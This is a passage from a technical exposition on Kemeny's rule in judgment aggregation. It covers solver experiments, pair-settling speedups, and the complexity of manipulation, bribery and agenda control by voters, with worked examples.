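With a small number m of plain issues, a computer can check all 2ᵐ judgment sets. A short constraint also helps because it mentions only a few issues, and the group can follow the majority on the rest. Having few people doesn't help on its own, because the problem is already hard with three.

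If no two people differ on more than h issues, every outcome is within distance h of somebody's judgment set. A set further than h from everyone would have a total distance of more than hn, while each person's own set has a total of at most h(n − 1). An algorithm therefore needs to check only the sets within distance h of a submitted one. With 11 people, 30 issues and h = 3, that is at most 49,786 of the more than a billion possible sets. But the number of sets to check rises quickly with h, and de Haan gives evidence that no algorithm can avoid a steep increase of this kind.

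Compound formulas make the problem harder because a single issue can be a very long formula, so checking whether a judgment set is consistent can be a SAT problem. If h and n are small, the binary search is short because it only covers values up to h(n − 1), but each oracle query can still be difficult.

### Experiments with solvers

Modern SAT solvers often solve large formulas quickly, although no real device can answer every NP question in one step. In *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation*, Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2023) use solvers for MaxSAT, a related problem in which some conditions are compulsory and breaking any of the others incurs a penalty. For Kemeny's rule, they make the constraint compulsory and add each majority answer as an optional condition, with its margin as the penalty. The lowest total penalty is then the smallest possible sum of overruled margins.

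Two runs of the solver answer a brave question. The first finds the lowest penalty, and the second finds the lowest penalty when φ is also compulsory. If the two penalties are equal, some outcome contains φ, and the second run returns one. For the technicians, the first run gives a penalty of 3. The second run, with "component 2 is faulty" compulsory, gives 4, so no outcome contains it.

Conati and colleagues tested the method on 405 real sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. They chose only elections in which no candidate beat every rival by a majority, so none had an obvious winner. For each election, they allowed the method 30 minutes to determine whether the first candidate on the list could come top in some outcome. They compared it with JA-ASP, an earlier program based on answer set programming, another general method of logical search. JA-ASP had the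 easier task of finding any one outcome.

| Rule | Elections solved with MaxSAT | Average time | Elections solved by JA-ASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 385 | 157 seconds | 37 |
| Slater | 378 | 192 seconds | 177 |
| MaxHamming | 63 | 1,555 seconds | 35 |

The average times appear to count each unsolved election as the full 30 minutes. If so, the average for Kemeny's rule over the solved elections would be about 72 seconds, and most of them took less than two seconds. The solver did far worse with MaxHamming, even though all three rules are complete for Θ₂ᵖ, so the complexity class is a poor guide to running times.

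The researchers also generated random rankings by 1,000 voters. Under Kemeny's rule, the MaxSAT method solved problems with up to 80 candidates (3,160 issues), while JA-ASP solved problems with up to 15 (105 issues). The number of voters has little effect on the solver, because only the margins enter the calculation. Real elections can be much easier to solve than random ones of the same size. The largest PrefLib problems that the MaxSAT method solved under Kemeny's rule had about 62,000 variables, or roughly 350 candidates.

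In *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (2024), the same researchers added methods based on integer programming, which represents each answer as 0 or 1 and the constraint as a list of inequalities. On real preference data, their programs handled much larger problems than the answer-set approach for all nine rules in the study. These tests used rankings, so they are weaker evidence about agendas such as a court's, where the links between issues can take any logical form.

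### Settling pairs before the search

For rankings, Phung and Hamel speed up the search by first settling the order of as many pairs of options as they can. The earlier group of twenty voters illustrates this. Its majorities form a cycle, putting b above c by 10 votes, a above b by 6, and c above a by 4.

Suppose a ranking puts b above a. If the two are next to each other, swapping them reduces the total distance by 6. If c is between them, the ranking is b > c > a, and moving a to the top reduces the total distance by 6 − 4 = 2. Either way the ranking is not optimal, so every optimal ranking puts a above b. Similar reasoning shows that every optimal ranking puts b above c, so the only optimal ranking is a > b > c.

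The general test applies to any pair in which a majority prefers x to y. A ranking that puts y above x can be corrected by moving y down to just below x or by moving x up to just above y. Both moves follow the majority on x and y, but may overrule majorities that involve the options in between. The test compares the margin between x and y with a weighted average of the possible losses from the two moves. If the margin is larger, at least one of the moves improves the ranking, so x is above y in every optimal ranking.

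An earlier test by Milosz and Hamel (2020) in effect gives the two moves equal weight, while Phung and Hamel choose the weights that make the test easiest to pass. In the example, suppose that c lies between b and a. Moving b down loses 10, and moving a up loses 4. The equal-weight average is 7, which is more than the pair's margin of 6, so the earlier test can't settle the pair. The new test puts all the weight on moving a up, and it settles the pair because 4 is less than 6. Each settled pair can reduce the number of options that could lie between two others, so Phung and Hamel repeat the test until it settles no more pairs.

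The pairs settled by this test, αMOT, hold in all optimal rankings, so they are cautious conclusions. An extended version, αMOTe, also uses some pairs whose margin exactly equals the possible loss. It guarantees only that at least one optimal ranking contains all the pairs it settles.

The three-voter Condorcet cycle shows why the extension must be selective. Each of the three majorities has a margin of 1, and each possible loss is also 1. Each majority preference holds in two of the three optimal rankings, but no ranking can contain all three because they form a cycle. αMOTe therefore adds only a selection of such pairs, chosen so that some optimal ranking is guaranteed to satisfy them all.

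This difference matters in Phung and Hamel's example with four voters and eight options. αMOT divides the options into blocks: 2, 3, 5 and 8 come first, then 1 and 7, then 4, then 6. This reduces the number of possible rankings from 40,320 to 48 without excluding any of the eight optimal ones. αMOTe leaves just one ranking, 2, 5, 8, 3, 1, 7, 4, 6, which is enough if the group wants any one outcome. But it does not show that the group cautiously puts 2 above 3, because two of the optimal rankings put 3 above 2.

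Phung and Hamel tested their methods on artificial elections with 100 options and 5 to 20 voters. When the voters agreed moderately, αMOT and the resulting division into blocks made the commercial solver Gurobi 100 to 600 times faster on average than it was with its usual shortcuts and an older way of forming blocks. When the votes were almost random, the speedup was only 1.5 to 6 times.

In larger tests with 500 options and ten voters, αMOT settled between 94% and almost 100% of all pairs, usually in less than half a second. In the tests with the least agreement, the remaining 6% of pairs still linked nearly all 500 options in a single block, so settling 94% did little to break up the problem. With real elections from PrefLib, the solver exceeded a five-minute limit in only four cases, all of which had a block of more than 200 options under the older method.

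## Misreporting, bribery and agenda control when there are several outcomes

Kemeny's rule lets votes on one issue influence the group's answer on another, so a person can sometimes get a better result by reporting a judgment set that is not their own. Social choice theorists call this manipulation. A resolute rule always returns a single outcome, so the person can judge the effect of a lie by comparing the outcome with and without it. Kemeny's rule can return several outcomes in each case, and whether the lie helped then depends on which of them the person compares.

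### Getting an answer into some outcome or every outcome

The simplest aim is to make the group give a certain list L of answers. In 2016, de Haan defined two problems of this kind under the name "exact manipulation". In both, the task is to decide whether a person can report a complete and consistent judgment set that gets L accepted, which means that all of L must be in at least one outcome in the brave version and in every outcome in the cautious version.

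As before, judge 3's honest report, (no, no, yes), leaves all three judges' sets tied. Reporting (yes, no, no) instead makes judge 2's set the only outcome, and either of the other two reports makes judge 1's set the only outcome.

| Wanted answers L | In some outcome (brave)? | In every outcome (cautious)? |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | yes, by honesty | no |
| ¬q | yes, by honesty | yes, by reporting (yes, no, no) |
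| p→q | yes, by honesty | yes, by reporting (yes, yes, yes) |
| ¬q and p→q | yes, by honesty | no |

The definitions include the honest report among the options, so a "yes" does not always mean that lying helps. For ¬q, the cautious answer is "yes" only because judge 3 can lie. If judge 3 is honest, judge 1's set, which accepts q, stays among the outcomes. Reporting (yes, no, no) removes it, but the panel then also accepts p and rejects p→q, and judge 3 disagrees with both answers.

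In the last row, judge 3 cannot secure both ¬q and p→q, because each needs a different lie and the judge can tell only one. This is consistent with cautious acceptance, under which a group that accepts two propositions always accepts them together.

A year later, de Haan (2017), in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Judgment Aggregation*, kept only the cautious version of manipulation and required L to be part of the manipulator's own judgments. By this definition, judge 3 can manipulate for ¬q but not for ¬p. The definition is simpler, but it excludes lies that only create a tie, which people can have good reasons to tell.

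### Comparing the outcomes before and after a lie

People may also want a result that is closer to their own views overall. De Haan measures closeness by a weighted Hamming distance, although the rule itself uses the unweighted distance.

Suppose judge 3 cares mostly about the ice, and gives p, q and p→q the weights 1, 5 and 1. If everyone reports honestly, the outcomes are at distances 6 (judge 1's set), 2 (judge 2's set) and 0 (judge 3's own set) from judge 3's judgments. If judge 3 instead reports (yes, no, no), the only outcome is the one at distance 2, so the lie rules out both the worst and the best of the honest outcomes.

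Technician 8, one of the eleven, judges that components 1 and 3 work and that components 2 and 4 do not, while the group's only outcome is that component 3 alone is faulty. Suppose technician 8 installed component 3 and gives it weight 5, with weight 1 for each of the others. The outcome is then at distance 7 from technician 8's true judgment. If technician 8 falsely reports that component 1 is faulty too, the majority judging that component 1 works shrinks from 8–3 to 7–4, the same size as the majority for component 3. Two outcomes now tie: only component 3 is faulty, at distance 7, or only component 1 is faulty, at distance 3.

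Honest reporting and misreporting can each produce several outcomes, so de Haan considers five ways to define a gain from misreporting. In the table, "old" outcomes result from honest reporting, "new" outcomes result from misreporting, and "closer" means closer to the person's true judgments.

| Version | Requirement | Judge 3's lie | Technician 8's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | every new outcome is closer than every old one | no | no |
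| Optimistic | some new outcome is closer than every old one | no | yes |
| Pessimistic | every new outcome is closer than some old one | yes | no |
| Superoptimistic | some new outcome is closer than some old one | yes | yes |
| Safe superoptimistic | as above, and no new outcome is further away than any old one | no | yes |

The optimistic version compares the best outcome from honesty with the best from lying, and the pessimistic version compares the worst outcomes. Judge 3's lie reduces the worst-case distance from 6 to 2, so it suits someone who expects ties to go against them. Lying also makes sense if the panel settles ties by an even lottery, because it reduces the average distance from 8/3 to 2. If a chair who favours judge 3 breaks the tie, judge 3 should be honest.

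The superoptimistic version, as de Haan words it, is flawed because an honest report can satisfy it. The outcomes then stay the same, and the best of them is closer than the worst. Judge 3 meets the requirement by telling the truth, since 0 is less than 6. So of the five versions, only the pessimistic one gives judge 3 a reason to lie. If judge 3 cared equally about all three issues, the old distances would be 2, 2 and 0 and every lie would lead to a distance of 2, so judge 3 would not have a reason to lie under any of them.

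Technician 8 can do better with an accomplice. If technician 9 tells the same lie, the majority for component 1 falls to 6–5, and the only outcome is that component 1 is faulty, which satisfies all five versions. If technician 9 has the same weights, neither gains by reporting truthfully instead, because component 3 would then return to the tie. De Haan's complexity results also cover coalitions, including ones that must be stable in this way.

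### What a successful lie looks like

If a lie works, then reporting J*, the best of the outcomes that lie produces, also works, so a manipulator does not have to consider every false report. Switching the report to J* reduces the total distance of J* by the distance between J* and the old report and, by the triangle inequality, reduces no other set's total by more. J* therefore still has a smaller total than every set it beat before, and no unwanted set can become an outcome. This holds for both exact versions and all five comparisons. Technician 8, for example, can create the same tie by reporting (no, yes, yes, yes), the diagnosis that only component 1 is faulty.

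It follows that people who only want their own complete judgment set to win should tell the truth. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, proved this in a more general setting called belief merging, where people may submit incomplete opinions. They defined "satisfaction indices", which score how well a result matches a person's opinion. For someone with a complete judgment set, three of their indices have simple meanings:

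- the weak drastic index is 1 if the person's set is among the outcomes, and 0 otherwise;
- the strong drastic index is 1 if the person's set is the only outcome, and 0 otherwise;
- the probabilistic index is the chance that an even lottery among the outcomes picks the person's set.

Lying cannot improve any of the first three measures, whatever the constraint. The fourth, the Dalal index, gives partial credit based on the distance from the person's set to the nearest outcome. People can raise it by lying, which amounts to optimistic manipulation with equal weights.

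Whether agents' judgments are complete can affect whether they gain by misreporting. In an example from Everaere and colleagues, three friends are planning a holiday. Marie would accept a long trip to both the seaside and the mountains, a short trip to the mountains, or a short holiday at home, and her friends each accept several plans too. If everyone is honest, three plans tie, including a long trip to the seaside only, which Marie does not want. If she pretends that the long trip to both places is unacceptable, the seaside plan moves further from her stated wishes and drops out of the tie, leaving two plans that she accepts.

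Suppose there is one outcome, K, under honesty and a different one, K′, after a lie. Then K′ must lose at least one answer on which K agreed with the liar's honest report. If K′ kept all of those answers, that report would match K′ on every issue where the two outcomes differ, and no other report could give K′ more support against K. For example, when technicians 8 and 9 clear component 3, they get a false finding against component 1.

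### Why it is hard to find a lie

De Haan proved that all seven versions of manipulation are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems of the form "is there an x such that for all y …". Finding out what the group accepts is complete for the lower class Θ₂ᵖ. Manipulation is in Σ₂ᵖ because a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm can make guesses and check them with an NP oracle. It uses binary search to find the smallest total distance before and after the lie, and these distances determine the outcomes. The remaining checks depend on the version.

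| Version | What the computer guesses | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | a report | no new outcome is as far away as the nearest old one |
| Pessimistic | a report | no new outcome is as far away as the furthest old one |
| Optimistic | a report and a new outcome | the new outcome is closer than the nearest old one |
| Superoptimistic | a report, a new outcome and an old outcome | the new outcome is closer than the old one |

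The safe version combines the cautious and superoptimistic procedures, but allows equal distances in the cautious procedure's comparison. For exact manipulation, the computer checks whether the outcomes contain L.

De Haan shows that the manipulation problem is as hard as any in Σ₂ᵖ by turning every question of the form "is there a plan that works whatever happens?" into an instance of it. The following example simplifies the 2017 proof. A walker has to decide whether to take a coat and whether to take the high road or the low road. Rain ruins the walk unless the walker has a coat and takes the high road, so the only plan that works in all weathers is to take the coat and the high road. With many decisions and unknowns, this kind of question is as hard as any in Σ₂ᵖ.

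Three people now vote on five issues: "coat", "no coat", "high road", "low road" and "the plan is weatherproof". A judgment set is admissible if it accepts all of the first four or rejects all of them, with either answer on the fifth. It is also admissible if it accepts exactly one option from each pair, but then it may reject "weatherproof" only if some weather would spoil the chosen plan.

| | Coat | No coat | High road | Low road | Weatherproof |
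|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, honest | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Member 2 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Member 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 1, lying | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

If member 1 is honest, the majority rejects everything, which is admissible. Member 1 wants the group to accept "weatherproof", although both of the others reject it. The other two disagree on the first four issues, so member 1 decides them. By lying, member 1 makes the majority choose the coat and the high road but still reject "weatherproof", which is inadmissible because no weather spoils that plan. Accepting "weatherproof" overrules one majority with a margin of 1, while any other repair overrules at least two, so the group accepts it. If member 1 had named a plan that rain would spoil, the majority's answers would have been admissible, and the group would have rejected "weatherproof".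 Member 1 can succeed only if a weatherproof plan exists, so anyone who can tell whether member 1 can succeed can also answer the original question.

If a group can be lined up so that, on every issue, those who honestly say yes are on one side and those who honestly say no are on the other, the honest outcome is easy to compute. De Haan points out that manipulation is still hard, even with only three people, because a lie can destroy this ordering.

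In this example there is only one outcome before the lie and one after, so "some outcome" and "every outcome" mean the same thing. The 2016 proof relies on a similar property. All the honest outcomes are equally far from the manipulator's judgments, and so are all the outcomes after any relevant lie, so one construction proves that all the versions are hard. It works even for a manipulator who cares equally about every issue. In the walking example, such a manipulator would have no reason to lie, because the honest outcome contradicts member 1 on one issue and the new outcome on two. The 2016 construction makes lying worthwhile by adding enough issues on which a successful lie changes the group's judgment to match the manipulator's.

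### Bribery

A briber is an outsider who can choose up to k people and dictate their judgment sets. De Haan defines the same seven versions of this problem. In five of them, the briber has a target judgment set and wants the outcomes to move closer to it. In the other two, the exact versions, the briber wants L in some outcome or in every outcome.

A briber who can afford only one of the eleven technicians has a wide choice of diagnoses. To get components 2 and 4 blamed, the briber can pay technician 4 to copy technicians 8–11. To get component 1 blamed, the briber can pay technician 5 to copy technicians 1–3. The margins on the four components then become 3, 3, 5 and 1, so overruling the majority on component 1 adds the least to the total distance. In both cases the new diagnosis is the only outcome, so the briber succeeds under both the cautious and the brave reading.

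All seven versions are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and the exact ones remain so even when the budget covers one person and L contains one answer. A large budget can make the problem easier, because a briber who can pay more than half of the group can have them all report the same consistent set, which then becomes the only outcome.

### Choosing the issues

Someone who controls the agenda can influence the result without changing anyone's answers. In de Haan's model, people have judgments on a large agenda in which some issues are compulsory. The controller chooses which of the other issues to include, and wants L to be in at least one outcome or in every outcome. Adding issues to a short agenda and deleting them from a long one are formally the same problem.

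As shown earlier, adding ¬p ∨ q to the climate panel's agenda puts p→q in every outcome. Deleting an issue is even more effective, because any two of the three majority judgments are consistent.

| Issue deleted | Panel's answers | What they imply about the deleted issue |
|---|---|---|
| none | three-way tie | – |
| p | ¬q and p→q | p is false |
| q | p and p→q | q is true |
| p→q | p and ¬q | p→q is false |

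De Haan's definition requires the wanted answers to be on the final agenda, so a chair who wants the panel to predict an ice-free Arctic Ocean does not count as successful after deleting q. But the panel would then publish two statements that together imply this prediction, so agenda control may be more effective in practice than the definition suggests.

The problem is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete under both the cautious and the brave reading, even if no issue is compulsory. The 2016 paper considers only exact versions, because it is unclear which list of issues a weighted distance should use when the agenda can change. The 2017 paper also mentions weighted versions.

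### What the hardness results do not show

Many researchers see computational hardness as a barrier to manipulation, and de Haan presents these results partly in those terms. But like the hardness results for computing outcomes, they concern only the worst case, and they don't show that lies are rare or usually hard to find. When an agenda has few issues, a manipulator can check every possible report. Judge 3 has four to try, for example, and technician 8 has thirteen.

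De Haan notes that even checking whether a given lie works requires solving an NP-complete problem. But a group that uses Kemeny's rule must already be able to compute outcomes, and a manipulator with the same software can test a lie by running the software twice. The only additional obstacle is finding a lie that works. The MaxSAT solvers that Conati and colleagues tested found Kemeny outcomes for most real elections within minutes, so it would be unwise to rely on the complexity class for protection against manipulation.

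Simple agendas can remove the barrier to manipulation altogether. Bredereck and Luo (2019) showed this in *Complexity of Manipulation in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas* for rules that vote on the premises and derive the conclusions. Under these rules, it is NP-hard in general to decide whether a judge can secure a list of wanted answers, but earlier proofs of this used long or complicated conclusions. If every conclusion is a Horn clause, a statement such as "not p, or not q, or r" with at most one unnegated premise, the problem takes polynomial time. If judges instead want the result to be close to their own judgments in Hamming distance, the problem is easy when every conclusion has the form "p or q", but NP-hard when every conclusion has the form "p or q or r". For Kemeny's rule, de Haan shows that manipulation remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if there is no constraint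 and every issue is a clause with three parts, such as "p or q or not r", but leaves further restrictions to future work.

All these problems assume that the manipulator knows everyone else's answers. Groups may be better protected when the manipulator doesn't know them. Judge 3's lie works because the other two judges disagree on q and p→q. If those two had both answered (yes, yes, yes), no report from judge 3 would change the outcome.

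### When the group acts on its cautious or brave conclusions

A group may act on its cautious or brave conclusions instead of picking one outcome. Haret and Wallner study manipulation under these two policies, which they call skeptical and credulous. In their award example, at least one of the candidates a, b and c must win. Person 1 wants b but not a, and has no opinion about c. Person 2 wants a and exactly one of the others. Person 3 wants b, and also wants c if a wins. Person 4 wants a alone, but considers reporting a and c instead.

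| Winners | Persons 1, 2 and 3 | Person 4, honest | Total | Person 4, lying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 + 1 + 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| b | 0 + 1 + 0 | 2 | **3** | 3 | 4 |
| c | 1 + 1 + 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| a and b | 1 + 0 + 1 | 1 | **3** | 2 | 4 |
| a and c | 2 + 0 + 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | **3** |
| b and c | 0 + 2 + 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| all three | 1 + 1 + 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | **3** |

If person 4 is honest, {b} and {a, b} tie, so the skeptical policy honours only b. If person 4 lies, {a, c} and {a, b, c} tie, so a and c receive awards. Haret and Wallner measure a person's satisfaction by counting the candidates on whom the final decision differs from that person's own view, so a lower count is better. Lying reduces person 4's count from 2 to 1.

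This lie helps person 4 only if the group refuses awards when in doubt. Under the credulous policy it would backfire, because the group would honour all three candidates instead of just a and b, and the result would differ from person 4's wishes on two candidates instead of one. If the group picks one of the tied results, the lie improves neither person 4's best case nor their worst, since with or without it one result is at distance 1 from their wishes and the other at distance 2.

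Haret and Wallner also consider people who want to get a candidate accepted (constructive manipulation) or rejected (destructive manipulation). Reversing every yes and no turns constructive manipulation under the skeptical policy into destructive manipulation under the credulous one, so results about one carry over to the other. They prove that a person who can achieve either aim can do so by submitting a complete opinion. Deciding whether a complete opinion can remove a candidate from the skeptical winners is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

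The paper's one positive result is that nobody can improve their satisfaction by lying, under either policy, if all opinions are complete and there is no constraint. The rule is then a majority vote on each candidate. If either condition fails, manipulation is possible. Kemeny's rule for judgments requires complete opinions, but groups mainly need it when their issues are logically linked, and those links are constraints that make manipulation possible.

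### Rankings: safe with three options but not with four

In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) studies voters who submit rankings and want the group's ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs of options as possible. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can reduce the number of disagreements by lying. Lederer credits Athanasoglou and colleagues with showing that Kemeny's rule is strategyproof for up to three options "with suitable tie-breaking".

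An example shows why that condition matters. Write abc for the ranking a > b > c, and suppose voter 1 holds abc and voter 2 holds cab. They agree only that a is above b, so abc, acb and cab tie. Suppose the group breaks ties by choosing the tied ranking that comes first on a fixed list, which starts with bac and then cab. If both voters report honestly, the group chooses cab, which disagrees with voter 1 on two pairs. If voter 1 instead reports bac, the exact reverse of voter 2's ranking, all six rankings tie and the group chooses bac, which disagrees with voter 1's true ranking on one pair.

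Lederer breaks ties using a fixed order of the options instead of a fixed list of whole rankings. Among the tied rankings, the group keeps those whose top option comes earliest in that order, then compares their second options, and so on. If bac comes first under this method, the order of the options must be b, a, c, which puts abc ahead of cab. Voter 1 then gets abc by reporting honestly. With three options, this method makes Kemeny's rule strategyproof for any number of voters. If the number of voters is odd, breaking ties with any fixed list of rankings also makes it strategyproof.

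The result also assumes that voters care equally about every pair. In the Condorcet cycle with abc, bca and cab, suppose the tie-breaker selects bca, and the voter with abc cares five times as much about having a above b as about either other pair. If this voter reports honestly, the outcome is bca, at a weighted distance of 6. Reporting cab makes cab the only outcome, at distance 2. The same lie gave judge 3 a pessimistic gain, but here the fixed tie-breaker makes the gain certain.

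With four options, voters can gain by misreporting even if they care equally about every pair. Lederer's first example has five voters with the rankings abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The only outcome is dabc, which disagrees with voter 4 on four pairs. If voter 4 reports cbda instead of bcda, Lederer gives the new outcome as cdab, which disagrees with voter 4's true ranking on three pairs. But acdb and dacb tie with cdab at a total distance of 13, and each disagrees with voter 4's true ranking on five pairs. The lie therefore helps voter 4 only if the tie-breaking order puts c ahead of a and d. With alphabetical tie-breaking, the group would choose acdb, and voter 4 would be worse off than with an honest report. In de Haan's terms, this manipulation is optimistic, but not cautious, pessimistic or safe.

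A nine-voter profile from one of Lederer's proofs gives a stronger example. The rankings are cdba, badc, dbac, cbad, adcb, cadb, dcba, dabc and abcd. With truthful reports, the only outcome is adcb, which disagrees with voter 3's ranking, dbac, on three pairs. If voter 3 reports dbca instead, the only outcome is dcba, which disagrees with dbac on two pairs. Since neither outcome is tied, the lie succeeds under all five of de Haan's comparisons.

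Other rules do not solve the problem. Lederer proves that, with four or more options and enough voters, no strategyproof rule always follows the majorities when they form a ranking. Even without that requirement, no strategyproof rule can both treat all voters alike and put x above y whenever every voter does, if there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. Both theorems hold for every way of breaking ties. Lederer found the second with a SAT solver and verified it with the proof assistant Isabelle.

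Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by lying, using the incentive ratio. This is the number of pairs on which the group agrees with a voter after the voter's best lie, divided by the number when the voter is honest, in the worst case. For Kemeny's rule with m ≥ 4 options, the ratio lies between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2. With ten options, that is between 35 and 45, so some voter could go from agreeing with the group on one pair to agreeing on at least 35 of the 45. A rule that orders options by the worst position any voter gives them has a ratio of only m − 2, or 8 for ten options, but it lets one voter push an option down the ranking however many others support it.
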